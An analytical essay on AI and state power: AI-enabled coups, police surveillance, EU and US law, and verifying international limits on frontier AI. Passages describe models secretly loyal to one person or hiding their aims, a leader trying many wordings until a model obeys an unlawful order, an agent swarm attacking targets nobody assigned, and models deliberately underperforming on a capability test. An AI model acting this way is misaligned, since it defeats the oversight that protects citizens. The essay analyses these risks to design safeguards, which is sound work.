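The Metropolitan Police tried fixed live facial recognition cameras on lampposts and buildings in Croydon, south London, from October 2025 to March 2026. Officers made 173 arrests in 24 operations, according to Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*. Crime in the area fell by 10.5 percent from the same period a year earlier, according to the force's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*. The arrests were a benefit, since those arrested included people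 wanted for kidnap and rape. The fall in crime is weaker evidence that the cameras helped, because crime may also have fallen in places without them. A court has upheld the force's use of the technology, as the force announced in *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*.

These systems do one narrow job, and some of their limits are a matter of choice. In the Australian trial, the software blurred the faces of people who weren't on the list and immediately deleted the images. Police could keep those images without buying new cameras. A much more capable AI could then combine them with tax records, phone locations and social media, and do the work of thousands of detectives.

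Forethought points out that governments often have legal powers they don't fully use because they lack staff. In a hypothetical city, people commit 100,000 minor offences a month, such as parking violations and errors on licence forms, and officials have time to pursue 2,000. With enough AI, officials could pursue all of them. They could also pursue every offence by the 500 people who organise the opposition and ignore everyone else's, and each prosecution might be lawful.

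### Three routes to a seizure of power

Forethought is mainly concerned that a few people, or even one, could use AI to take over a state, including an established democracy. It is referring to AI far stronger than today's, which would surpass the best human experts at weapons design, hacking and political strategy.

One route is an AI workforce openly loyal to a single leader. A head of state is often the lawful commander of the armed forces, so a demand for robots that obey the commander can sound reasonable. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army rushes to buy robots that follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody has decided which takes priority when the two conflict.

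Another is a hidden loyalty. The head of an AI company might order its AI systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would do the same to its successors, until secretly loyal systems were running parts of the army. Researchers have already built models that hide their aims until they can act on them. Forethought thinks it would currently be very difficult to make a major model secretly loyal without anyone noticing, but that it would become easier if AI did most of the development work and fewer people were there to notice.

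A small group could also seize power if it alone had access to the strongest AI. It could hack the army's autonomous weapons, build its own in secret, or use superhuman political advice to remove the limits on its power one at a time. It might not have to defeat the whole army. Some past coups succeeded with a few battalions because other forces stayed out.

Dividing access among companies makes this last route harder, because a group with one strong model can't count on outclassing everyone else. It also helps against hidden loyalties, since one company can use its models to examine another's. It does little to prevent open loyalty to a leader, because a president could buy obedient robots from five competing suppliers.

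These arguments are about the future, and the scenarios are invented. Hadshar (2025), in *Extreme power concentration*, ranks the danger among the world's most pressing problems, but acknowledges that mature democracies almost never have coups and that powerful people will fight to keep their power. AI progress may also give many groups strong models. Nobody can reliably quantify the risk. But two of the routes require armies or governments to hand a great deal of work to machines, and military competition pushes them to do that sooner and with less testing.

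### Why it matters that people can refuse

Even a dictator needs soldiers to carry out orders and officials to run the country. Say a plot needs 1,000 soldiers, and each independently has a 1 percent chance of refusing and raising the alarm. The chance that nobody does is about 1 in 23,000. If machines do most of the work and the plot needs only ten people, that chance rises to 90 percent.

Real soldiers don't decide independently, and many have obeyed terrible orders, so this check often fails. But a leader who needs thousands of people has to worry that they will refuse, and even asking them beforehand whether they would obey is dangerous.

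If a thousand robots run the same model, a leader who wants them to carry out an unlawful order has to get only one model to comply, rather than persuade a thousand people. The leader can also test different wordings of the order in private. If the model refuses 99 percent of the time, and each new wording gets an independent answer, someone who tries 500 wordings has a better than 99 percent chance of finding one that works. The leader could then send that wording to every robot at once. A general who approached 500 colonels in turn would probably be arrested before reaching the last one.

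Officials too can refuse, work slowly or tell a journalist. Forethought is especially concerned about AI replacing staff in bodies meant to check the executive, such as electoral commissions.

### Which remedies would hold

AI might also refuse orders more reliably than people do. A conscript may obey because he fears an armed officer or harm to his family, and a model can't be threatened in those ways. Forethought therefore wants developers to train AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help with a coup.

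This would stop some plainly illegal orders, such as one to arrest the members of a parliament. It would be much less useful in a constitutional crisis, when two authorities both claim the law is on their side, and it wouldn't stop the selective prosecutions described above. A leader could change the law first or split a plan into tasks that look harmless. Anyone who holds the weights can also train the model to stop refusing. Governments may not want such models anyway. The Pentagon considered Claude, which had refused some official requests, a security risk, and an American appeals court has accepted that view.

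Forethought tentatively suggests a simpler rule for fully autonomous weapons, that they should never fire on their own country's citizens. A leader who wanted to attack citizens would then need human troops. Inspectors could test this rule more easily than a general instruction to obey the law, although the weapons would still have to tell citizens from invaders.

Refusals are no protection if a model has a hidden loyalty and is only pretending to follow the rules. Auditors would look for a hidden loyalty by examining the model's internal workings, its training data and the code that produced it. They might miss it if they had weaker AI than the developer, saw only part of the evidence, or relied on an auditing model with the same loyalty. A digital fingerprint of the weights, stored in several places, would show whether anyone had altered the model after the audit, but not whether the audit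 had missed something. An audit also wouldn't stop a government from openly ordering a model that obeys one person.

Some abuses appear only as a pattern. One request for a politician's travel history could belong to a fraud inquiry, but 300 requests about members of the same party would be hard to explain. Forethought recommends logging how people use powerful models and reviewing the logs across many sessions. This works only if outsiders can read the records and the people under scrutiny can't edit them, for example because the system immediately sends a copy of each entry to a court. Agencies will object, sometimes rightly, that the records would expose secret operations. Forethought's answer is to show full versions to trusted outsiders, including legislators from all major parties, and to publish redacted ones. Records help only if somebody can still act on them, so they would be of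 little use after a successful coup.

Requiring several people to approve a dangerous order can stop abuse before it happens. If each of four officials has a 10 percent chance of approving an abusive request, and they decide independently, the chance that all four approve it is 1 in 10,000. If the same leader can dismiss all four, their decisions aren't independent, and the chance may be close to 10 percent. People who answer to different institutions, such as a general, a judge and a member of the opposition, would be a better choice. Armies would resist this for decisions that have to be quick. Forethought suggests another arrangement, in which different officers each command a small group of autonomous weapons, so a senior commander who wants to use many of them has to go through human subordinates.

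Legislatures, courts, inspectors and defence lawyers could also get models as strong as the government's. A parliamentary committee with last year's model might not understand what the government's current one was doing. Equal models would reduce the danger of exclusive access, but a defence lawyer would also need the police's data and enough computing power to analyse it. If everyone used the same supplier, a hidden loyalty in its models could affect the courts as well as the police.

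Sharing strong models also makes theft and misuse more likely, so Forethought would set different access rules for different abilities. It would share strategic advice widely, give hacking ability first to the people who protect critical systems, and restrict weapons design, with several government bodies overseeing it. Even with a better model, a court has no troops of its own, so a judge who finds an order illegal still depends on other people, or other machines, to obey the ruling.

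None of these remedies has been tested against a real attempt to seize power with AI, and Hadshar notes that people in authority may remove them once they become inconvenient. Forethought replies, plausibly, that many people would seize power only if they had an easy opportunity, so even removable safeguards would prevent some attempts. It also argues that a government can't change a supplier's terms of service by itself, but that looks less reassuring now that the Pentagon has avoided Anthropic's terms by turning to other companies.

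### A request to search a whole city

A child has disappeared in a city of two million people. Police ask an AI system to search a day's camera footage, number-plate readings and phone locations for anyone whose movements fit the kidnapper's. If the system flags one innocent person in 10,000, it will list about 200 innocent people, and it may still miss the kidnapper.

A month later, the same force makes almost the same request, this time for the place and hours of a demonstration against the government. The police say somebody there hit an officer. They may be telling the truth, or they may want a list of demonstrators.

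| Check | Search for the kidnapper | Search of the demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses unlawful orders | It runs the search | It probably runs the search, because the stated reason is lawful |
| Auditors look for hidden loyalties | Invented test cases may show whether it protects particular people | The same tests may show whether it flags the government's critics more often |
| A judge has to approve | The judge allows one day's data for the whole city | The judge allows only the street and the minutes of the assault |
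| An inspector reads the records | They show whether police deleted the data on the 200 | They show whether anyone later used the list for another purpose |
| The defence has an equally strong model | A lawyer can show how many other people fit the pattern | A lawyer can do the same for anyone charged, but demonstrators who face no charge may have no lawyer |

The judge's approval is the most useful check here, because a judge can narrow the search without guessing the police's motives. The model's refusals help least, since the two requests look nearly the same. But a kidnapped child may not survive a long wait for a hearing, so the police need a way to start before a judge rules.

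### What European and American law cover

The European Union's AI Act has a rule of this kind for live facial recognition. Article 5, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, bans police from using it in public places, with three exceptions. They may use it to search for particular victims or missing people, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to look for suspects in certain serious crimes. National law must permit the use, and a judge or independent authority must approve it in advance and limit its time, area and targets. In an emergency, police can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. If the request is refused, they must stop immediately and delete all data and results.

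The search for the child would qualify, but the search of the demonstration would only if the assault were on the list of serious crimes. Police couldn't take legal action against any of the 200 people solely because the system had flagged them. Article 5 also forbids using a personality profile alone to predict that someone will commit a crime.

Most of the city search falls outside these rules on live recognition, which don't cover phone locations, number plates or facial recognition on stored footage. The Act treats much other police AI as high-risk and imposes duties on its suppliers and users, but an amendment in July 2026 postponed those duties. The delay covers law enforcement, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as 2 December 2027, 16 months later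 than planned. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and a heavier compliance burden than expected. It kept the police rules in Article 5 and added bans on AI that makes child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. For now, the search of stored data is governed mainly by data-protection law and each country's criminal procedure.

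The Act doesn't apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the July amendment kept this exclusion, which is in Article 2. The exclusion applies no matter who does the work, including a private contractor.

The word "exclusively" matters when one public body shares a tool with another. If an army lends the police a drone that recognises faces, the Act applies because the police are using it, and they need a judge's approval to fly it over a demonstration. If the country's intelligence service films the same demonstration with the same drone for national security, the Act requires no approval. It is less clear what should happen if the service then gives the police a list of names.

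A government that wants to avoid the Act therefore has a reason to describe policing as national security. *The AI Act National Security Exception*, an analysis on the constitutional law website Verfassungsblog, argues that the exception contradicts earlier EU case law and that national and public security are hard to tell apart. A court ruling could narrow the exception. The European Commission's guidelines already call for a narrow reading, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, but a court can apply that reading only if it finds out what the intelligence service did.

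The United States has no comparable federal law on police use of AI. Its constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week of a suspect's phone locations from a phone company. But courts usually rule on a technology only after police have used it for years, and the rules on facial recognition vary between states and cities. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 restricts the use of soldiers as police, but it does much less to restrict software that the military gives to police.

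Gaps in the law also weaken technical remedies. A model that refuses only unlawful orders protects citizens no better than the law does. A contract for "any lawful use", which the Pentagon now demands, permits every kind of surveillance that legislators and courts haven't yet forbidden.

### Private agents and lawful investigation

If police could read everyone's AI agent, they would hardly need the city's cameras. In Meta's essay, Zuckerberg promises people a "fully private mode" in which neither Meta nor any other provider can see their information or give anyone access to it. He compares this to WhatsApp, whose encryption prevents the company from reading messages. He also says that the government must have the tools to enforce the law. He says AI companies should help police identify people who misuse their systems, but he doesn't explain how Meta would identify misuse that it can't see.

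The case for privacy is stronger for agents than it was for phones. An agent that manages somebody's health, money and friendships would hold more private information than any diary. If Meta could open it for the police, a hacker who broke into Meta might open it too, and so might a later government with worse intentions. People who organise against an abusive government would need to plan without that government listening, so citizens' agents could do little to balance the state's power if the state could read them all.

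A private agent, however, could do more for criminals than WhatsApp, which only conceals what they say to each other. It could write malicious software and do the work of a team of experts. This creates a new problem for investigators, because criminals who once needed accomplices, any of whom might have gone to the police, would no longer need them. An automated army is dangerous for the same reason on a larger scale, since it replaces soldiers who might refuse orders.

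Police would still have other evidence. Criminals have to buy materials, move money and travel, and a court can let officers seize a suspect's device. A company can also train an agent to refuse dangerous requests without reading anyone's conversations. But if nobody can see the failed attempts, a criminal can try 500 wordings of the same request, just as a dictator can.

One compromise would be to keep ordinary help private and offer advanced hacking or biological abilities only in a mode that keeps records. A company could enforce this on its own machines without weakening encryption for other uses. Neither this rule nor a general ban on private agents would affect people who run open-weight models themselves. A ban would mostly take privacy away from people who obey the law, so the compromise seems better, at least while few people can run the models with the most dangerous abilities.

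Officials should not have a private mode when they use the state's strongest models for work, because nobody could then inspect the records that might reveal an abuse of power. This rule would not cover a minister's personal agent at home. Ministers are entitled to private lives too, but one who wanted to plan a seizure of power would probably use that agent to do it.

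## Limits that rival powers could agree and verify

Although two rival states can't both stay ahead, they can both stay below a limit. Whether they do depends largely on what each could gain by cheating. Suppose a state gains *G* if it breaks the limit unnoticed and loses *L* if inspectors catch it, and the chance of being caught is *d*. Cheating is worthwhile if (1 − *d*)*G* > *dL*, so inspectors can deter it only if *d* is at least *G*/(*G* + *L*). If the gain from a secret superintelligence would be 10 and the loss from being caught would be 2, inspectors need an 83 percent chance of catching a violation. If the gain would be only 2, a 50 percent chance is enough.

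Inspectors also have to detect cheating early enough for other states to respond. If a cheating state needs a year to build something dangerous, catching it in the second month leaves the others ten months to act. Both points are reasons to set limits that stop states well short of a decisive advantage.

### Slowing down while staying ahead

The best-known plan is pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capability without stopping it. Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, proposes it in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and gives two reasons. AI began to speed up its own development sharply around the summer, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and other targets that nobody had told them to attack. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet.

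He proposes three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Anthropic has already committed to this.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

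In November, Amodei (2026) turned this into an outline for American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law would let the government block risky training and would make a company wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If AI could produce a better successor in 30 days, a company could go through 12 generations in a year without a wait, but only three with a 90-day wait. If AI needed only ten days, the figures would be 36 and fewer than four. The rule has the most effect when development is fastest, which is also when a rival who ignored it would gain the most.

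The plan could work well among American companies, because all of them would have to wait, and evaluators inside a company would have a fair chance of noticing if it didn't wait. The race between countries would continue, because Amodei wants the democracies to stay ahead. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, he worried that if the United States and China were "neck and neck", nothing would stop either from continuing.

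His plan therefore depends on how long the American lead is. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports that Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by the size of their lead. Suppose American companies are six months ahead and cut their speed to half of China's. After a year they have made six months of progress and China has made twelve, so the lead is gone and they have gained six months for safety work. Amodei hopes for "an extra year or two", but the best Chinese open-weight model is about three months behind the best closed models on sale. Unreleased American models may make the real lead longer. Even so, he probably can't get his year or two unless China slows down too.

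One way to slow China is to deny it chips. Part 2 combines strict export controls and talks with China, and *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists three chip bills that Amodei supports. Anthropic has argued that democracies already have a substantial lead in computing power and mainly need to avoid squandering it. China might also slow down by some unknown amount without being forced to, because its developers learn partly from American models.

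Ordinary safety rules would set a country back far less than a 90-day wait. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that they would add 1 to 2 percent to the cost of training, which would reduce American computing power from 10 times China's to about 9.8 times. That seems a good answer to people who oppose all safety rules because of competition with China. It doesn't apply to the wait, which would delay work rather than make training more expensive.

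Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he asks what it is supposed to lead in. One country could have the best model while the other has more robots, factories and drones. He also thinks Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI may escape human control while assuming that China's AI would obey China. The contradiction is less serious than he suggests, because a government that doesn't know which outcome to expect has reason to fear both. His warning that Beijing could see an overwhelming American lead as "a closing window" is harder to answer. Fear of such a window is a motive for preventive war, and export controls designed to widen the lead make the warning more relevant.

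In *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*, Goertzel (2026) finds much of the safety concern reasonable but thinks sincere worry is "thoroughly tangled up with crass self-interest". He thinks competition for limited resources can push any person, company or country into grandiosity, not just Amodei, so the aim shouldn't be to get AGI into the right hands. If he is right, a long American lead is a poor safeguard, because the United States would face the same pressures as China. This supports checks on whoever leads, which Amodei's evaluators would partly provide.

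Others suspect a commercial motive. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry was shaping regulation to suit itself, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is much friendlier to regulation but also points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. A speed limit could preserve the companies' current ranking.

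However, some of the plan would be an odd choice for a company seeking protection. According to the passages Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and doesn't want compliance to shield companies from lawsuits. A waiting period would also be hardest on the company whose models are improving fastest, which may well be Anthropic. Suspicion of the company's motives is a good reason to have somebody other than AI companies write the rules and choose the evaluators, but it isn't much of a reason to have no rules.

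### A ceiling on capability

A shared ceiling on AI capability doesn't require anyone to lead. On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on how far their models may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The ceiling would rise in stages, and a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one.

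They suggest measuring capability by perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text. If a model gives each word that actually comes next a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8. A better model might give each a probability of one in four, for a perplexity of 4. (When the probabilities vary, perplexity is 1 divided by their geometric mean.) Because better models have lower perplexity, a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity.

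This measure has an advantage for rivals who distrust each other, because an outsider could check it by running the model on an agreed text that the developer hadn't seen, without learning much about how the developer built the model.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and that a limit based on it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, can make it much better at hacking, for instance, without making it better at predicting the next word of a novel. A company that had reached the perplexity floor could keep making its model more dangerous this way. It could also train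 the model to predict badly on purpose.

Kaplan's objections seem strong enough to rule out using perplexity alone. A wider set of tests would be harder to game but would reveal more, and developers would argue over what to include. Pachocki and Kaplan had both signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July statement by 1,171 AI company employees, which said that the world lacks the technical tools to pace progress deliberately. Their disagreement shows that work on those tools is still at an early stage.

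A ceiling would remove the reward for rushing past it if everybody submitted their strongest models for testing. The race would continue below the ceiling, and a company could gain a great deal by submitting one model and secretly using a better one. Altman and Brockman addressed their proposal to companies, so governments would still have to extend it to Chinese developers and their own armed forces.

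### A moratorium

Under a moratorium, everybody stops training stronger models until they agree that it is safe to continue. According to Astral Codex Ten, the campaign group Pause AI wants an international treaty that China also signs, and expects China to want it too if enforcement is good enough. If the race is a trust dilemma, as Katzke and Futerman argue, China should prefer to stop as long as the United States does. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first and because he doesn't want to lose the benefits.

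A moratorium removes most of the motive to race while it lasts, because no rival is advancing. But a power that cheated would gain more than it would under any looser limit, possibly sole possession of superintelligence. Inspectors would therefore need a very good chance of finding hidden work.

Rival powers might at first be able to agree on a limit and verify it. Suppose that training a stronger model takes 100,000 chips three months. A state that hid 5,000 chips would need five years to do the same. But if training methods become three times as efficient each year, the same run will need only a ninth as much computing after two years, and a state that started then with 5,000 hidden chips would finish in under seven months. The powers would have to lower the treaty's limit every year or slow research into efficiency, research that a small team can do without a large data centre.

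A pause would also have to cover chips. If both sides kept building data centres during the pause, each would be preparing to race as soon as it ended, and each would see the other doing so.

### One project run jointly

The rivals could instead build superintelligence together. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose that only one international institution be allowed to develop advanced AI, with its members enforcing a moratorium on everyone else. Scientists from each country could watch one another at work, and members would share the benefits.

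A joint project would do more than the other arrangements to remove the motive to be first, because no single country would be. Inspectors would still need to look for secret projects elsewhere, and those projects would be more dangerous than under a plain moratorium, because a scientist could take the joint project's methods home or copy its weights. A government that used them in a hidden data centre could start at the frontier instead of years behind it.

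The members would also compete for control over what the system worked on and who could use it for defence. A country that was outvoted might regret giving up its own programme. If the members did agree, they would have created the single holder of superintelligence that Zuckerberg warns about.

The United States proposed something similar for nuclear energy in 1946. Under the Baruch Plan, an international authority would have owned the most dangerous parts of the industry. The Americans would have given up their bombs only once the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted them to disarm first. A joint AI project would face the same problem of who goes first, because the leading country would have to share its methods before it knew whether the others would keep their promises.

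### What inspectors could check

Rival states could agree to give each other lists of their large data centres and check those lists against satellite photographs. Big sites are hard to hide because they need cooling equipment, power lines and substations. But a photograph shows only that a data centre exists, not whether it is training a model or serving customers.

Monitoring power use can reveal large violations, but it often misses the small ones that become dangerous as AI methods improve. If each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, 100,000 chips use 140 megawatts, roughly as much as 115,000 American homes. A state would struggle to hide that, but a site with 5,000 chips uses 7 megawatts and could pass for a factory.

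Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, so states could verify a limit on them by registering each chip when it leaves the factory. Inspectors would pick serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips at short notice. If a state had registered a million chips and moved 10,000 of them to a secret site, inspectors who asked for 500 would have a 99 percent chance of picking at least one missing chip. If the state had moved only 1,000, the chance would be 39 percent. The method fails for chips that were never registered, so inspectors would need access to Chinese chip factories as well as Taiwanese ones. The starting count would also be uncertain. CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024.

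Inspectors inside a data centre can check how its chips are connected, read records and talk to staff, who may reveal things missing from the records. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic show that outsiders can learn a lot this way. But Anthropic invited METR and decided what METR could publish. A government would probably be much less welcoming to inspectors from a rival.

**Checks on what a chip has computed** are the hardest part of verification and the most valuable, because they could distinguish permitted from forbidden work. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) describes a design in which chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they are training. The developer later hands over a record of the whole run, and the inspector repeats parts of it to see whether the fingerprints match. If the record has 1,000 segments and the developer has falsified 50,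 an inspector who repeats 60 at random has a 95 percent chance of catching at least one falsified segment, using 6 percent of the original run's computation.

Under the proposal for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, a secure processor next to each chip would check every job against the agreed rules and block forbidden ones. The two sides could then change the rules without replacing the chips.

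| Method | What exists in December 2026 | What is still a design |
|---|---|---|
| Declared data centres | Satellite photographs of large sites | An agreed list that rivals exchange |
| Power use | Electricity companies' own meters | Sharing readings with a rival |
| Chip counting | Sellers' records, export licences and optional Nvidia software that shows which country a chip is in | A worldwide register with spot checks |
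| Inspectors on site | Evaluators inside some American companies, by invitation | Inspectors from a rival state or an international agency |
| Checks on computation | Chips that can confirm what software they are running, which companies sell to protect customers' data | Repeating parts of a rival's training run, and chips that refuse forbidden work |

Existing chip protections weren't built to resist a government that owns the chips and can take them apart. In 2025 researchers with physical access to the machine defeated related protections on Intel and AMD processors using less than $1,000 of equipment. Better enclosures may help, but the United States and China would each have to trust that the other hadn't found a way in.

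Reinforcement learning has made limits on training harder to verify. Much of it consists of a model attempting tasks over and over, which from the outside looks much like a model working for customers. A rule that limits only traditional training could miss it, but inspectors would have to look into ordinary commercial use to enforce a rule that covers everything.

Verification methods are stronger together than separately, because a state that cheated would need unregistered chips, a hidden power supply and a staff in which nobody talked. A first agreement could rely on site lists, power readings and chip counts, which mainly require political consent, and add checks on computation once those checks worked. It would have to set its limits low enough that a small undetected violation would bring little advantage.

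### Enough openness to reassure a rival, but not to help it

Every inspection gives a rival information it could use. Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this is the main obstacle to arms control in general. Monitoring has to reveal enough to prove compliance without endangering the inspected state, and often no level of monitoring does both.

Inspections can be used for spying. In the 1990s, American intelligence used the United Nations inspections in Iraq as cover to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government. An inspector in an AI data centre could bring back training methods, note which cooling plant would be easiest to sabotage, or find a way to steal the model's weights.

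The United States has most to lose by revealing its methods, which account for part of its lead, while China would worry more about revealing how many chips it has. China has much less computing power than the United States, so an exact count would show how far behind it was, and a freeze at present levels would keep it behind. China would probably demand something in return, such as an equal limit for both countries or permission to buy more chips. Those demands would be hard to reconcile with Amodei's wish to maintain export controls, unless Washington is willing to relax them as part of a deal.

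Quantities are generally safer to reveal than methods. Satellites already show where the largest data centres are, so listing them gives an attacker little new information. Checks on computation are riskier because they could expose the model's weights, but an inspector may need only a yes or no. The two governments could examine a computer together, seal it in a room, and let the developer load the training record. The computer would report whether the run stayed within the limit, and both sides would then watch the developer destroy the computer's memory. Britain and Norway spent years developing a comparable device to confirm that an object is a nuclear warhead without revealing its design. No arms-control treaty has used such a device, which suggests that equipment both the owner and the inspector trust is hard to make.

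### A treaty that held and a treaty that one side broke

The United States and the Soviet Union signed START I in 1991. The treaty limited each side to 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads under its counting rules. Russia took over the Soviet obligations, and both Russia and the United States met the limits by December 2001. The treaty expired on schedule in 2009.

The START I treaty had detailed rules that let each side check the other's missiles without learning too much about them. Inspectors could count the warheads on a missile while covers hid their shape. With some exceptions, each side had to send data from missile tests unencrypted, so that the other could check what the missile could do. The treaty worked partly because of good inspection, but also because Russia could no longer afford its old arsenal and had little reason to cheat.

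The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention banned biological weapons but provided no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history, much of it inside an apparently civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments were suspicious but learned the scale of the programme only when one of its senior scientists defected in 1989. Ken Alibek, who helped run the programme, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were cheating too.

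Data centres, like the missiles covered by START, are large, expensive and can be counted. Models and algorithms are more like microbes, because a spy can carry them in a pocket and the same equipment serves peaceful and military purposes, as a fermenter can make a vaccine or a weapon. Rival powers would therefore probably do best to limit hardware and be more suspicious of promises about software. The 1989 defection is also a reason to protect whistleblowers, who may reveal a hidden project that satellites and meters miss.

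Limits on superintelligence would differ from past arms control in other ways. A stock of chips can become three times as effective each year as methods improve, while a missile does not, so a count of chips would become out of date much faster. START covered weapons that governments owned, whereas private companies own most of the relevant chips. And the Soviet programme, though large, never gave Moscow a decisive advantage, but cheating on a superintelligence agreement might give one.

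Later attempts to add inspections to the convention faced the same trade-off. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft, arguing that it would expose commercial secrets and biodefence work without reliably catching cheats. Governments that sign a ban and leave inspections for later may never agree on them.

### Diplomacy at the start of December 2026

The United States and China are discussing AI, but not yet limits on it. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to warn each other about AI incidents, but the talks left out chip export controls (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). President Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails at the time (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

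The two governments agreed to the warning channel and a regular dialogue during President Xi Jinping's visit to the United States that week. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that they would also speed up work on military crisis communications. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both governments' official texts, which are nearly identical, but the US text uses "super intelligence", Trump's new name for AI, where the Chinese text uses "AI". The difference hardly matters for a hotline, but a treaty limiting superintelligence would need to define it.

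A warning channel could prevent an accidental war. If a swarm of American AI agents escaped and attacked Chinese hospitals, Washington could tell Beijing that it was an accident and help to stop it. This would work only if Beijing believed the message, and a government that had planned the attack might send the same one. In mid-November neither side had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

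Bessent also expects the two countries to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The dialogue involves no commitment to slow development, as ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) pointed out. Shared tests would still be a useful start, because a capability ceiling would work only if both sides measured the same thing.

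Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global rules on AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they agreed on "minimum guardrails" and discussed superintelligence without defining it.

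The most specific result is on military AI. Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions by AI, and that AI shouldn't carry out major military actions autonomously, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes beyond the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. But Bessent referred first to "any military decisions" and then to launching a "major military operation", and the second, narrower version would leave most uses of AI in a war unrestricted. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. Satellites can't detect whether an officer approved an action, so this promise would be among the hardest to verify.

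Meanwhile, both governments are tightening control over AI technology. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in other countries' data centres. Bessent said American companies had to keep their lead, which he called the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

China had proposed export controls of its own on 16 October. The draft covers 23 AI technologies, including some models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Companies would need permission to deploy restricted models abroad, but foreigners could still use them through websites and apps. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licences. China's commerce ministry says that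 most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim is to prevent misuse. These controls don't limit what China builds, and they could make the rivals' capabilities harder to compare if Chinese companies published less. But officials who license exports will have to learn what their companies' models can do, which a government needs to know before it can promise limits to anyone else.

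Wider efforts have more supporters but are weaker. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign. Two weeks later UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Trump had rejected global rules four days earlier.

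Such efforts could still be useful without the two main rivals. Other countries could train inspectors and test verification methods in their own data centres, so that Washington and Beijing would have working methods if they decided they wanted them.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they also have to settle tariff cuts and the future of a trade truce. They could make the warning channel more useful there by agreeing on what counts as an incident and who will be available to answer calls at any hour. This would not require either country to admit inspectors or give up chips.
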